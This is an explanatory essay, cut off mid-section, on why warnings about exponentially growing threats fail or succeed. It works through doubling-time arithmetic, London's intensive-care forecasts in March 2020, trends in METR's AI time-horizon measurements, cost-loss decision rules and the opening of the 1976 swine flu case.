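# Warnings About Exponential Threats: Why They Are Ignored and What Made Some Succeed

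## What an exponential threat is, and what it means to heed a warning

An exponential threat is a danger that grows by a constant percentage each period, so it doubles at regular intervals. The early spread of a new virus is the standard example. Such a threat stays small for most of its life and then becomes large within a few doublings. This makes it hard to warn about, because there is little visible harm when action would be easiest. People have given warnings of roughly this kind about epidemics, financial crises, damage to the ozone layer, climate change and, more recently, artificial intelligence. Some of these warnings led to action in time, but many did not, including some that didn't warrant action.

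### Growth by doubling

A quantity that grows exponentially follows the formula x(t) = x₀ × 2^(t/T), where x₀ is the starting amount and T is the time the quantity takes to double. This doubling time is about 70 divided by the percentage growth per period, so something that grows by 7 percent a year doubles in about ten years. Exponential growth can be slow. A population that grows by 1 percent a year takes about 70 years to double.

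The usual illustration of an exponential threat is an old French riddle that the environmental scientist Donella Meadows (1989) retold to make a point about reaction time. In her version, a water lily in a pond doubles in size every day and will cover the whole pond in 30 days, choking everything else in the water. The owner decides to wait until it covers half the pond before cutting it back. That happens on day 29, leaving one day to act.

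Counting backwards shows why the owner was so relaxed. The lily covers a quarter of the pond on day 28, about 3 percent on day 25 and a tenth of one percent on day 20. The last three doublings add 87.5 percent of the final area, and the last one alone adds half. A bigger pond would hardly help. *Exponential growth and doubling time*, a classroom exercise from the American science teachers' association (NSTA), describes a bottle whose contents double every minute and fill it at noon. Three extra bottles of the same size would take only two more minutes to fill. The exercise also includes a question, with no strict answer, about the day on which the people who love the pond noticed that they had a problem.

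Exponential growth always slows eventually. World oil consumption grew by about 7 percent a year until the 1970s, which meant, according to Meadows, that every ten years the world burned as much oil as in all previous history. Then the growth broke off. It could not have continued indefinitely, because by her calculation even an Earth made entirely of crude oil would last only 342 years if consumption kept growing at that rate. The nineteenth-century mathematician Pierre François Verhulst described the most common pattern, the logistic curve, which looks exponential at first and flattens as it nears a ceiling. "It will level off" is therefore a true reply to almost any exponential warning, but often a useless one. The lily also stops spreading, but only once it has covered the pond. The listener needs to know whether the ceiling is below the level that does the harm, and that is seldom clear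 from early data.

### How well the four kinds of threat fit

Few dangers double as regularly as the lily, but epidemics come closest in their early stages. While almost nobody is immune, each infected person infects R others on average, where R is the effective reproduction number. If R is above 1, infections multiply by R in every generation, the interval between one round of infections and the next. *Mechanics of pandemics* explains that a measure that starts one generation later must therefore control an outbreak about R times larger. This factor compounds, so with R at 2.5, a government that waits three generations faces roughly sixteen times as many infections. *The challenges of modeling and forecasting the spread of COVID-19* finds exponential growth in the early data of several countries.

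Not all outbreaks grow exponentially. The examples in the review *Mathematical epidemiology* include HIV/AIDS in the United States and the Ebola epidemic of 2013–2015 in West Africa. The Ebola epidemic looked exponential at first but consisted of many local outbreaks, out of step with one another, each growing more slowly than exponentially. *Is it growing exponentially fast?* describes such outbreaks with the equation C′ = rCᵖ, where C is the cumulative number of cases, C′ the rate at which new ones appear, r a growth rate and p a number between 0 and 1. At p = 1 the growth is exponential, and at p = 0 the same number of new cases appears every day. At p = ½ the total rises with the square of time, and each doubling takes about 1.4 times as long as the one before. A forecaster who assumed p = 1 in that last outbreak would predict a catastrophe on a date when none would occur.

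Financial contagion tends to depart from exponential growth in the other direction, by growing faster. When some depositors or lenders withdraw, the bank must sell assets. The sales push prices down, which weakens other banks that hold the same assets, and more people withdraw. Each withdrawal also gives the remaining depositors a better reason to hurry, so the growth rate itself rises. If we let p in the epidemic equation go up to 2, which the epidemiologists do not do, each doubling takes half as long as the one before, and infinitely many doublings fit into a finite time. No real bank run keeps to such a formula, but its growth does speed up, so a forecast based on yesterday's doubling time will be too optimistic. Unlike a virus, depositors can also hear the warning, and may run because of it.

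Measures of AI capability are different, because no known mechanism makes them double. The best-known measure comes from METR, a research non-profit that tests AI systems. METR times skilled professionals on a set of software tasks, then estimates the length of task at which a given AI succeeds half the time. It calls this length the AI's 50 percent time horizon. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, has a horizon of about four minutes. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, an exponential curve fits the time horizons of models released between 2019 and March 2025 much better than a straight line does.

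The trend is still a fitted curve, and its doubling time depends on the years one includes. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) quotes METR's figures of 196 days for 2019–2025 and 131 days since 2023. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, the statisticians Nguyen and Fithian (2026) point out that the horizons are calculated without using release dates, so the exponential growth is "entirely empirical". It counts in the pattern's favour that the method did not build it in, but nothing in the method explains why the pattern should last. They also found that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for an AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

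Trends of this sort can change pace, and lately they have sped up. OpenAI has published a record of how well its successive base models predict a fixed sample of the company's own code, scored so that lower is better. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) estimates that the score fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since, seven times as fast. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted eight kinds of curve to four other measures and found that three had sped up. Those three are weighted towards programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers. Several curves fitted about equally well, and the analysts could not give a precise growth rate. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that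 these capabilities are also getting harder to measure, and METR considers readings above 16 hours unreliable with its present tasks.

AI also differs from the pond in that the lily's spread is itself the harm, while a time horizon measures an ability that may or may not lead to harm. Anyone warning about AI therefore has to defend two claims, that the trend will continue and that what it measures matters. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, attacks the second. He compares horizons extrapolated from benchmark scores with the companies' own data on real work, and finds the extrapolations 33 times too long for OpenAI and 41 times too long for Google, at an 80 percent success rate. This is a serious objection to reading the benchmark as a description of the workplace, but it is less reassuring than it looks, because a factor of 33 is only about five doublings, or under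 two years at 131 days each. The gap would be more reassuring if it kept widening, and Naam argues that it is.

Warming fits the exponential model least. Carbon dioxide accumulates, and the temperature depends mainly on the total that people have emitted so far. If emissions grow by a constant percentage, the total does too, and in 1989 Meadows counted greenhouse gases among the things that were growing exponentially. But the danger does not depend on doubling. The pond would have been safe if its owner had merely stopped the lily from growing, whereas if the world merely stopped its emissions from growing, warming would continue in roughly a straight line until net emissions fell to about zero. A month's delay in an epidemic multiplies the problem, while a year's delay on climate adds one more year's emissions, which then stay. The chemicals that thin the ozone layer also accumulate and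 linger for decades. As with the pond, the time to act on these slow build-ups passes while the effects still look small. The delays are also long, because power stations, vehicles and buildings last for decades.

### Heeded warnings, false alarms and misses

A heeded warning is one that led to protective action within the usable time, the period when a measure could still take effect before the danger reached a critical level. A false alarm is a warning of a harm that would not have happened even if nobody had acted. A miss is a real threat that nobody acted against in time, whether or not anyone warned of it.

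| | People took protective action in time | People did nothing, or acted too late |
|---|---|---|
| **The threat was real** (harm would have come if nobody had acted) | Heeded warning | Miss |
| **The threat was not real** (no harm would have come in any case) | False alarm that people acted on, at the cost of needless measures | False alarm that people disregarded, at little cost |

A heeded warning can be worth giving even if most of the harm still occurs. A day's notice of a storm or heatwave can cut the damage by up to 30 percent, according to a figure from United Nations agencies cited in *Bridging gaps in research and practice for early warning systems* (Pescaroli, Dryhurst and Karagiannis, 2025).

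"Real" in the table refers to what would have happened without action, which nobody observes. After a complete success, the two cells on the left look alike, because in both cases people made an effort and no disaster came. Both cells on the right contain ignored warnings, but people were wrong to ignore only those in the upper one. People also tend to remember the ignored warnings that came true and forget the rest. Any estimate of how often societies ignore good warnings therefore has to count the bad ones too.

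Even in the upper cell, being wrong about the outcome is different from having decided badly. Suppose that ten warnings look equally credible, only one is real, and nobody can tell which. Acting on each one costs $1 million. If the real threat would do $5 million of harm, acting on all ten would cost $10 million to save $5 million, so a government that disregards them all has decided sensibly, even though it misses the real one. If the harm would be $100 million, the same government has decided badly, even though it is right about nine of the ten. The historical record alone therefore does not show whether someone who disbelieved a warning had good reasons, because luck also affects whether they turned out to be right.

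False alarms also do harm beyond the needless measures they prompt. Pescaroli and colleagues note that researchers caution against "over-warning" because it can undermine the credibility of the message. Whoever gives the next warning is then less likely to be believed.

### Where a warning can fail

Between the first sign of a real threat and a measure that works, a warning can fail at five points.

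1. Nobody issues it, because those who see the growth cannot say how much time is left, think the evidence too thin, or fear what a mistake would cost them.
2. The audience does not understand it, often through exponential-growth bias, the tendency to underestimate exponential growth by treating it as closer to a straight line.
3. The audience understands it but does not believe it, and here much depends on the messenger: Pescaroli and colleagues report that people are likelier to protect themselves when the message comes from a source they find credible, such as a weather service.
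4. The people in charge believe it and still do not act, for reasons that Monnier, Benett and colleagues, in *Warning Without Response*, list for armed conflict: they want more certainty, their mandates are ambiguous, and nobody has agreed what should trigger a response.
5. They act, but too late for the measure to work in time, a particular danger when the threat doubles quickly and measures take effect slowly, the combination that Pellis, Scarabel and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges in control of COVID-19*, put into the subtitle of their paper.

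## Estimating how much time is left

To estimate how much time is left, a forecaster needs to know how large the threat is now (x), the level at which it does serious harm (K), how fast it is growing, and how long a countermeasure takes to work (D, the response delay). The calculation has four steps.

1. Find the growth rate r from two counts, x₁ at time t₁ and x₂ at time t₂: r = ln(x₂/x₁) / (t₂ − t₁), where ln is the natural logarithm. With more than two counts, plot their logarithms against time and take the slope of the straight line that fits best.
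2. Turn the growth rate into a doubling time: T = ln 2 / r, or about 0.69 / r.
3. Find the time until the threat reaches the critical level: T × log₂(K/x). Here log₂(K/x) is the number of doublings left.
4. Subtract the response delay: usable time = T × log₂(K/x) − D.

London's early Covid-19 figures illustrate the first two steps. On 21 March 2020, British ministers heard that the city had 193 Covid-19 patients in intensive care, up from 143 the day before, according to extracts of official papers published by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry. The growth rate is ln(193/143) = 0.30 a day, and the doubling time is 0.69/0.30 = 2.3 days. The shortcut of dividing 70 by the percentage growth is accurate only for slow growth. For this 35 percent rise, it would give 2 days. One day's change is too little data for a forecast, but the arithmetic is the same for a month of data.

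An error in the doubling time usually distorts the estimate most, because the time left is the doubling time multiplied by the number of doublings remaining. If the doubling time is 40 percent shorter than estimated, so is the time left. Errors in the present size or the critical level matter less, because the number of doublings depends only on the logarithm of their ratio. A forecaster who counts 100 patients when there are 200 overestimates the time left by one doubling time, however many doublings remain. Likewise, a hospital system that doubles its beds gains one doubling time.

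Usable time can be negative, which means the threat will pass the critical level before a measure started today can work. The measure may still be worth taking. By the time it works, the threat will have grown to x × 2^(D/T), and every doubling time spent waiting to start doubles that figure.

### London's intensive-care beds in March 2020

On 18 March 2020 Chris Whitty, England's chief medical officer, sent the prime minister a paper called "Protecting London". Whitty wrote that London had 800 intensive-care beds, with more than 100 in use and numbers doubling every five to six days, so normal capacity would run out in 15 days. Going from 100 to 800 takes three doublings, which is 15 days at five days each and 18 at six, so Whitty's figure was the early end of his range.

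The other half of the calculation is the response delay. SPI-M-O, the modelling subgroup of the government's Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies (SAGE), wrote in its *Consensus view on Covid-19* (20 March 2020) that any measure would take two to three weeks to affect intensive-care admissions, and that school closures would take one to two weeks longer. The delay arises because people already infected will still develop symptoms, and some will later need a ventilator, whatever the government does.

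The table repeats Whitty's calculation with other doubling times. Three days is the short end of SPI-M-O's 20 March estimate, and 3.7 and 4.2 days are the limits of a retrospective estimate in Neil Ferguson's *Second Witness Statement* to the Inquiry (2023). Ferguson, an epidemiologist at Imperial College London, led one of the main modelling teams. The last column assumes that nothing else slows the growth.

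| Doubling time | Days until 800 beds are full | Usable time if measures take 2 weeks | Usable time if measures take 3 weeks | Patients in intensive care when measures start to work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 days | 18 | 4 days | −3 days | 500 to 1,100 |
| 5 days | 15 | 1 day | −6 days | 700 to 1,800 |
| 4.2 days | 12.6 | −1.4 days | −8.4 days | 1,000 to 3,200 |
| 3.7 days | 11.1 | −2.9 days | −9.9 days | 1,400 to 5,100 |
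| 3 days | 9 | −5 days | −12 days | 2,500 to 12,800 |

By Whitty's figures, a measure begun that day could just work in time if it took only two weeks to take effect. By Ferguson's figures, it was already too late to keep London within its 800 beds, and the question was how far London would exceed them. A difference of one or two days in the doubling time therefore changed the kind of decision ministers faced.

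The bed count was also uncertain. Whitty assumed that hospitals could give every intensive-care bed to Covid-19 patients, but specialists thought they could free between a third and a half of them, according to the head of the National Health Service (NHS) on 21 March. With 400 beds, only two doublings are left, or ten days at Whitty's five-day rate. But the NHS was aiming for about 3,100 beds in London, including some in private hospitals. That is nearly four times as many as Whitty assumed and would allow nearly two more doublings, or about ten days if numbers double every five days and only six if they double every three.

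### When the advisers revised the doubling time

Five documents show most of what the advisers thought: SPI-M-O's statement of 10 February (2020), its *Consensus Statement on 2019 Novel Coronavirus (Covid-19)* (2020) of 2 March, the *SAGE 17 minutes* (2020) of 18 March, SPI-M-O's view of 20 March, and the *SAGE 18 minutes* (2020) of 23 March. The Inquiry's extracts and SAGE's minutes of 16 March add to these.

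| Date (2020) | Who | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 10 February | SPI-M-O | 3–5 days, in Hubei |
| 2 March | SPI-M-O | 4–6 days, in Wuhan |
| 16 March | SAGE | 5–6 days, UK cases |
| 18 March | SAGE, in the *SAGE 17 minutes* | 5–7 days, UK |
| 20 March | SPI-M-O | 3–5 days, UK intensive care |
| 20 March | Whitty, to ministers | 4–5 days, UK infections |
| 21 March | Patrick Vallance, to ministers | slightly under 5 days |
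| 23 March | SAGE, in the *SAGE 18 minutes* | 3–4 days, UK intensive care |

In February, the modellers' range for the doubling time in China included the figure later estimated for Britain. By mid-March, SAGE had moved to a longer estimate. It shortened that estimate between 18 and 23 March, the week in which ministers closed schools and then ordered a lockdown.

Patrick Vallance, then the government's chief scientific adviser and chair of SAGE, dated it earlier. In July 2020 he told a House of Commons committee that SAGE changed its advice in mid-March because the epidemic was doubling every three days rather than every six or seven. He later told the Inquiry that information from 13 March "unambiguously showed" a bigger and faster epidemic, and that SAGE's advice of 18 March followed from it. If so, ministers had about a week's warning of the faster growth before the lockdown.

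James Annan, a climate scientist, wrote to the Inquiry that the documents contradict this. On 16 March SAGE's figure was still five to six days, and Vallance himself said about five at that day's televised press conference. No official document gave a figure close to three days until 20 March. Annan suggests that Vallance mixed up the weekend of 14–15 March with the following one. He also argues that SAGE wasn't pressing for stricter action than ministers were taking. On 18 March it expected the measures already announced to have a significant effect if people complied.

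Annan is right about the doubling time, as the table shows. But Vallance may also be right that the data of 13 March revealed many more cases than SAGE had known of. The extra cases raise x in the formula and leave T unchanged, and they would have been a good reason for alarm even with a five-day doubling time. SAGE's advice did harden on 18 March, when it recommended closing schools nationally as soon as practicable. The minutes are also limited as evidence because, by Ferguson's account, they emphasised agreement within SAGE more than disagreement. Some advisers may have privately expected faster growth. The 16 March report by Ferguson's own team explored a range that included doubling times of 3.7 to 4.2 days. Even so, the prime minister was given Whitty's estimate of five to six days two days later.

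### Why early estimates go wrong

A constant error in the counts does not change the estimated doubling time. If hospitals report every admission four days late, or testing always finds one case in ten, the curve shifts on a log scale but its slope stays the same. The estimate becomes unreliable when the delay or the share of cases found changes while the epidemic is growing.

Late reports make growth look slower than it is, because the most recent days are the least complete. Suppose hospital admissions double every three days, so that the true numbers on four successive days are 100, 126, 159 and 200. If hospitals have so far reported all of the first day's admissions, 95 percent of the second's, 80 percent of the third's and 60 percent of the fourth's, the forecaster sees 100, 120, 127 and 120, and admissions seem to have stopped growing.

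When testing expands, confirmed cases grow faster than infections. If infections double every five days and the share detected by testing doubles every seven, the two growth rates add up, and confirmed cases double every 2.9 days. Once laboratories reach their limit, confirmed cases flatten even though infections do not. Britain could run about 6,000 tests a day on 18 March and hoped to reach 25,000, so its case counts could have overstated or understated the growth of infections.

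Intensive-care numbers depend less on testing, but they are small and lag behind infections. They were also unstable. SAGE counted 62 London patients on 17 March, Whitty's paper of the next day gave more than 100, and by 21 March there were 193. A rise from 62 to 193 in four days would mean a doubling time of under two and a half days, faster than anyone later estimated. Some of the rise was presumably due to better reporting, since SAGE noted that the hospital surveillance data had improved but not yet settled. SPI-M-O also warned on 20 March that the virus might be spreading inside hospitals, in which case the number of intensive-care patients could be growing faster than infections outside.

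Modellers can correct for a known delay. *Estimating number of cases and spread of coronavirus disease (COVID-19)*, from the London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine (LSHTM), assumes that new cases follow the curve A × e^(Bt), where t is the number of days since 16 February. It uses the delays between first symptoms and critical care among early British patients to calculate how many critical care admissions that curve would produce each day, then chooses the values of A and B that best match the actual admissions. The resulting B is the growth rate, corrected for the delay. The method still needs enough admissions to fit the curve, and these come late.

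Borrowing an estimate from another country avoids the wait but adds a different uncertainty. *Key Epidemiological Parameters of COVID-19*, a review by a World Health Organization modelling group, found early estimates of the doubling time ranging from 2.3 to 7.4 days. At those rates, London's three doublings would have taken anywhere from 7 to 22 days.

Committees can delay even good estimates. SPI-M-O preferred figures that several teams had reached independently, and Ferguson illustrates the resulting delay with the share of infected people who die. His group published its first estimate on 11 February, but SPI-M-O did not include one in its consensus statement until March. *Chapter 5*, the modelling part of a UK government technical report on the pandemic, defends the practice because agreement between models, though slower, makes the result much more robust. Both points are right, but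 an epidemic that doubles every four days doubles about five times in three weeks. SAGE's members also had access to an LSHTM paper on the demand for intensive care, *Nowcasting the COVID-19 ICU demand in England* (2020), at their meeting on 23 March, but they did not discuss it.

On 2 March, SPI-M-O told the government that accurate estimates would probably take weeks after the virus became widespread in Britain. The measures needed about as long to work. When a threat grows this fast, a government that waits for an accurate doubling time uses up the time its measures need before it introduces them.

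### Whether growth will continue

Step 3 assumes that growth will stay exponential until the threat reaches the critical level. Real exponential growth always slows eventually, so a forecaster has to check whether it has already begun to slow.

A logistic curve flattens towards a ceiling L, and its growth rate at size x is r × (1 − x/L), where r is the early growth rate. The doubling time is 11 percent longer at a tenth of the ceiling, 33 percent longer at a quarter, and twice as long at half. If the estimated doubling time could be wrong by a fifth, a forecaster can't distinguish a logistic curve from an exponential one until the threat has passed about a sixth of its ceiling, when fewer than three doublings remain. Early data are therefore a poor guide to where growth will end. METR doesn't fit a logistic curve to its time horizons because, it says, small differences in the early points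 produce very different ceilings.

Several signs together make a real slowdown more likely:

- The doubling time gets longer over several successive periods, by more than the likely error in each.
- It gets longer in more than one measure. For an epidemic, that means admissions and deaths as well as confirmed cases.
- Something that could slow the growth has already happened, such as people cutting their contacts.
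- The measure still has room to rise. A test on which the best score is already 98 percent will show a slowdown whatever the AI can do.

Changes in behaviour can often be measured before their effect on hospital admissions. On 18 March SAGE asked for data on whether people were complying, since reliable health data would take two to three weeks. By 23 March footfall at London's transport hubs had fallen by 80 to 90 percent over a weekend, although footfall in its parks had trebled. It was too early for admissions to reflect any of this. On 24 March the prime minister told his Cabinet that he was optimistic about signs that the virus might not be spreading exponentially. Hospital data could not yet have supported that optimism, because the measures of 16 March were eight days old and needed at least 14 to affect intensive care numbers. His optimism turned out to be partly justified, since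 within a couple of weeks admissions were rising linearly and London's beds, by then about 1,000, had not filled.

Projections are least reliable when a wave is turning. The UK government's technical report describes them as especially volatile at that stage and unable to predict the timing or height of a peak.

### Stating a range

Because all four inputs are uncertain, the result should be a range. The simplest way to get one is to run the calculation twice, once with the most worrying plausible value of every input and once with the least worrying. For London on 18 March, doubling times of three and six days mean that beds would have filled between 27 March and 5 April. Measures that began on 18 March would have started to reduce admissions between 1 and 8 April. Comparing the two ranges shows that measures could work in time only if growth was slow and the measures took effect quickly,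 which readers could not tell from "in 15 days".

A range should come with some indication of which parts are likely. British planners worked with a "reasonable worst case", and SAGE put Ferguson's estimate of the infection fatality rate into it as a compromise. He thinks this was a mistake because people assume that a worst case, almost by definition, will not happen, so his team's estimate reached policymakers as an unlikely extreme. He would have preferred plans for several levels of severity, which the government could narrow down as data came in. He also points out that nobody formally compared the consequences of overreacting with those of underreacting. Planners need that comparison to decide which end of the range to plan for, and they cannot get it from growth data.

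### How accurate forecasts of AI progress have been

Some published forecasts about AI gave dates that have now passed, so they can be used to check these methods. In the summer of 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 subject experts and "superforecasters", people with a proven record of accurate predictions, 172 questions about threats to humanity. In *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, the institute scored their answers to the 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025.

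Both groups underestimated AI progress. On four questions about benchmarks, which are standard tests for AI systems, the experts had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 24.6 percent and the superforecasters 9.7 percent. The biggest surprise was the International Mathematical Olympiad, where AI reached gold-medal level in July 2025. The experts had given that a probability of 8.6 percent and the superforecasters 2.3 percent. The four results reflect the same underlying progress, so they are weaker evidence than four independent surprises would be.

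The forecasters were too optimistic about some technologies. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 to $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50, according to the institute's summary, *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. They also expected machines that take carbon dioxide out of the air to capture 0.32 to 0.60 million tonnes a year, but the machines captured only 0.01 million.

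Individual forecasters did no better than two simple rules, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's answers made forecasts considerably more accurate, but still no better than extending the trend. Many of the questions concerned rare events that did not happen or quantities that move slowly, so this is limited evidence for relying on trend lines. The institute also found no relation between accuracy on these questions and beliefs about the risk of catastrophe. A good record on benchmarks therefore gives little reason to trust someone's view of the long-term danger, whether it is alarming or reassuring.

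An earlier experiment had a similar result. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes how the researcher Jacob Steinhardt tracked forecasts of benchmark scores from 2021 to 2023. Machine-learning experts and superforecasters both guessed too low at first. By the second year the experts had improved, but the superforecasters were still guessing too low.

Forecasts for 2025 were better. Epoch AI analysed a survey in which 421 people, mostly readers of the AI Digest's newsletter and posts, predicted what the best scores on five benchmarks would be at the end of that year.

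| Benchmark | What it tests | Score at the time of the forecast | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | open-ended machine-learning problems (1 = human expert) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified | fixing real software faults | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | professional hacking competitions | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld | simple tasks on a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
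| FrontierMath | very hard mathematics | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

Two forecasts were almost exact, one was too high, and the OSWorld score was 13 points higher than expected. The Cybench forecast missed by 20 points. Judging by the written explanations, Epoch AI thinks some people did not extend the existing trend and others expected companies to avoid publishing high hacking scores.

This record is better than the one from 2022, but the two groups faced different tasks. The 2025 forecasters looked one year ahead instead of three. Most worked in AI or had studied it, and half expected AI that could outperform people at every task by 2030. OpenAI's o3 model also appeared while the survey was open and raised the best FrontierMath score from 2 to 24 percent, so some forecasters may have started from a much better baseline. They were less accurate about revenue and public opinion. Their median forecast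 for the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI was $16 billion, but the actual figure was $30.4 billion. They also expected 2 percent of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem, and about 0.6 percent did.

### Where METR's trend stands

Unlike a benchmark scored in percent, METR's time horizons have no ceiling in principle, and their doubling time has been getting shorter. METR's first estimate was about seven months for 2019 to 2025. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, estimated it at about 185 days during 2024 and 135 days during 2025. In November 2026 METR published new measurements by Kinniment and colleagues, using longer tasks than before. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and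 that the doubling time is about 110 days.

Part of the earlier shortening in the doubling time came from a change in how it was measured. When METR changed its tasks in January 2026, its estimate of the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, according to *METR have released Time Horizons 1.1*, a post on the forum LessWrong. METR acknowledges in *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) that the trend depends somewhat on the mix of tasks. Of the 31 tasks that take a person more than eight hours, METR had timed people on only five and estimated the times for the rest.

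*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculates METR's figures to allow for uncertainty about how long people take to do the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version. The horizons themselves could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but that is only 1.2 doublings, or a little over four months at the present pace. The doubling time itself would be wrong if METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people, a possible bias that remains untested.

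Estimates for single models are much less certain than the trend. For Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists a 50 percent time horizon of about 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5.3 to 60.6 hours. The ends of that interval are three and a half doublings apart, or more than a year of progress. A slowdown or leap inferred from one model is therefore probably noise.

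The choice of which years to fit can matter more than any of this. In early 2026, a METR researcher wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities again* that forecasts made only a month earlier already looked much too conservative. The best measured horizon had been about five hours, and the long-run trend of slightly less than two doublings a year implied somewhat under 20 hours by the end of 2026. Starting from five hours in November 2025, the recent doubling time of 131 days gives about 35 hours a year later, while the older figure of 210 days gives 17. METR now reports a horizon of about a working week. The tasks changed in between, so the comparison is rough, but the recent trend did clearly better.

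As with an epidemic, the question is whether the trend will hold, and there are few signs of slowing on tasks that a computer can check. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) reports that METR found capabilities advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025 (interval 1.3 to 3 times) and saw no bottleneck that would stop them from speeding up further. Outsiders cannot check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

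The results are different for tasks that are harder to check. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR also asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. One explanation is that they are trained with reinforcement learning, which works best where a computer can confirm the answer. Naam adds that the horizon on OpenAI's internal work grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the extrapolated benchmarks did. Similarly, in March 2020, intensive-care patients and infections seemed to be doubling at different speeds, and the forecast depended on which of them mattered.

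Step 3 can only be partly applied to AI. The horizon is now 40 hours, so it must double 5.6 times to reach a working year of 2,000 hours. That would take about 20 months if it doubles every 3.6 months, and over three years if it goes back to doubling every seven. But nobody has shown that harm begins at a working year in the way that it begins when 800 beds are full, and nobody knows the response delay for a law or a treaty.

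For AI, the closest equivalent to a hospital's bed count is a danger level that a company has defined in advance. OpenAI would rate a model "high" for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons if, among other things, it gave someone with basic training meaningful help in creating such a threat. Epoch AI's forecasters put the chance of reaching that level during 2025 at 30 percent, and OpenAI's models reached it.

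## Deciding when the evidence justifies a warning

Whether to raise the alarm depends on more than the time left, because the threat may not be real and protection costs something either way. Weather forecasters and economists make such choices with the cost-loss rule. If protection costs C and avoids a loss of L, it is worthwhile whenever the probability of the harm is greater than C/L. A fruit grower who can spend $500 to save a $10,000 crop from frost should do so whenever the chance of frost is above 5 percent.

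Anyone who follows this rule will often protect against things that do not happen. On nights when the chance of frost is 6 percent, the grower wastes the $500 about 16 times for every frost, and still comes out ahead. In 2008 three-quarters of the tornado warnings from the US National Weather Service ended without a confirmed tornado. Such warnings can still be worth following, because a family loses only half an hour by going down to the basement and may be killed if it stays upstairs.

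The threshold also differs between listeners. A hospital and a cinema have different costs and losses in the same epidemic, so they should act at different probabilities. A forecaster who issues only a yes-or-no alarm has to pick one threshold for both, usually without knowing their costs. If the forecaster gives a probability instead, each can apply its own threshold.

### When the threat is doubling

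The simple rule compares acting now with never acting. When a threat is growing, people can also wait for better evidence, and they usually want to. But waiting makes the job bigger with each doubling, and protection that starts late may not prevent all the harm.

Suppose that protection costs 5 now and avoids a loss of 100, and that the threat has a 10 percent chance of being real. That chance is higher than C/L, which is 5 percent, so protecting now is better than never protecting. Suppose also that after two doublings everyone will know whether the threat is real, but protection will cost 20.

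| Choice | Cost if the threat is real (10%) | Cost if it is not (90%) | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protect now | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Never protect | 100 | 0 | 10 |
| Wait, and late protection works fully | 20 | 0 | 2 |
| Wait, and late protection saves only half | 20 + 50 = 70 | 0 | 7 |

If late protection would still prevent the whole loss, waiting is the best choice, because nine times out of ten nobody has to pay anything. If it would prevent only half, acting now is better. The probability is the same in both cases, so the choice depends entirely on how well late protection works. The two options break even when it prevents 70 percent of the loss.

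In general, waiting costs p × (C₂ + (1 − s) × L) on average, where p is the probability that the threat is real, C₂ is the later price of protection, L is the loss without protection, and s is the share of that loss that late protection prevents. Acting now is better when it costs less than this. With the numbers above, if late protection prevents the whole loss, acting now is better when the threat is more than 25 percent likely. If late protection prevents only half the loss, the threshold falls to just over 7 percent.

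The formula also limits how long it is worth waiting. If the cost of protection doubles each time the threat does, and late protection works fully, waiting n doublings is worthwhile only while 2ⁿ is less than 1/p. If the threat has a 10 percent chance of being real, the limit is just over three doublings, and at 40 percent it is just over one. For London's intensive-care numbers in March 2020, three doublings meant 9 to 15 days.

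Both assumptions behind waiting can fail. Two doublings may not settle the question, in which case the delay has achieved little except making the response harder. And s is rarely 1 once waiting has used up the time available to act. People who want to wait for more evidence should therefore be able to say what they expect to learn, by when, and what they could still do then.

### The 1976 swine flu programme

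The standard example of a false alarm is the American campaign against swine flu in 1976. *The Swine Flu Affair* (Neustadt and Fineberg, 1978) reconstructs the campaign, drawing on interviews with the main participants. The new health secretary, Joseph Califano, requested the study from Richard Neustadt, a scholar of government, and Harvey Fineberg, a public health specialist, both at Harvard.

In January 1976 respiratory illness broke out at Fort Dix, an army training centre in New Jersey where several thousand recruits had just arrived. One recruit died in early February. Laboratories found a swine influenza virus in samples from him and a few others, and blood tests later indicated that the virus had infected a few hundred men. According to Government Executive's *Flu's Fine Line* (2009), nobody had seen swine flu in humans since the 1920s. Scientists believed that the virus was related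 to the one behind the 1918 pandemic, which killed about half a million Americans, and that most people under 50 had no immunity. But nobody could find it spreading outside the base.

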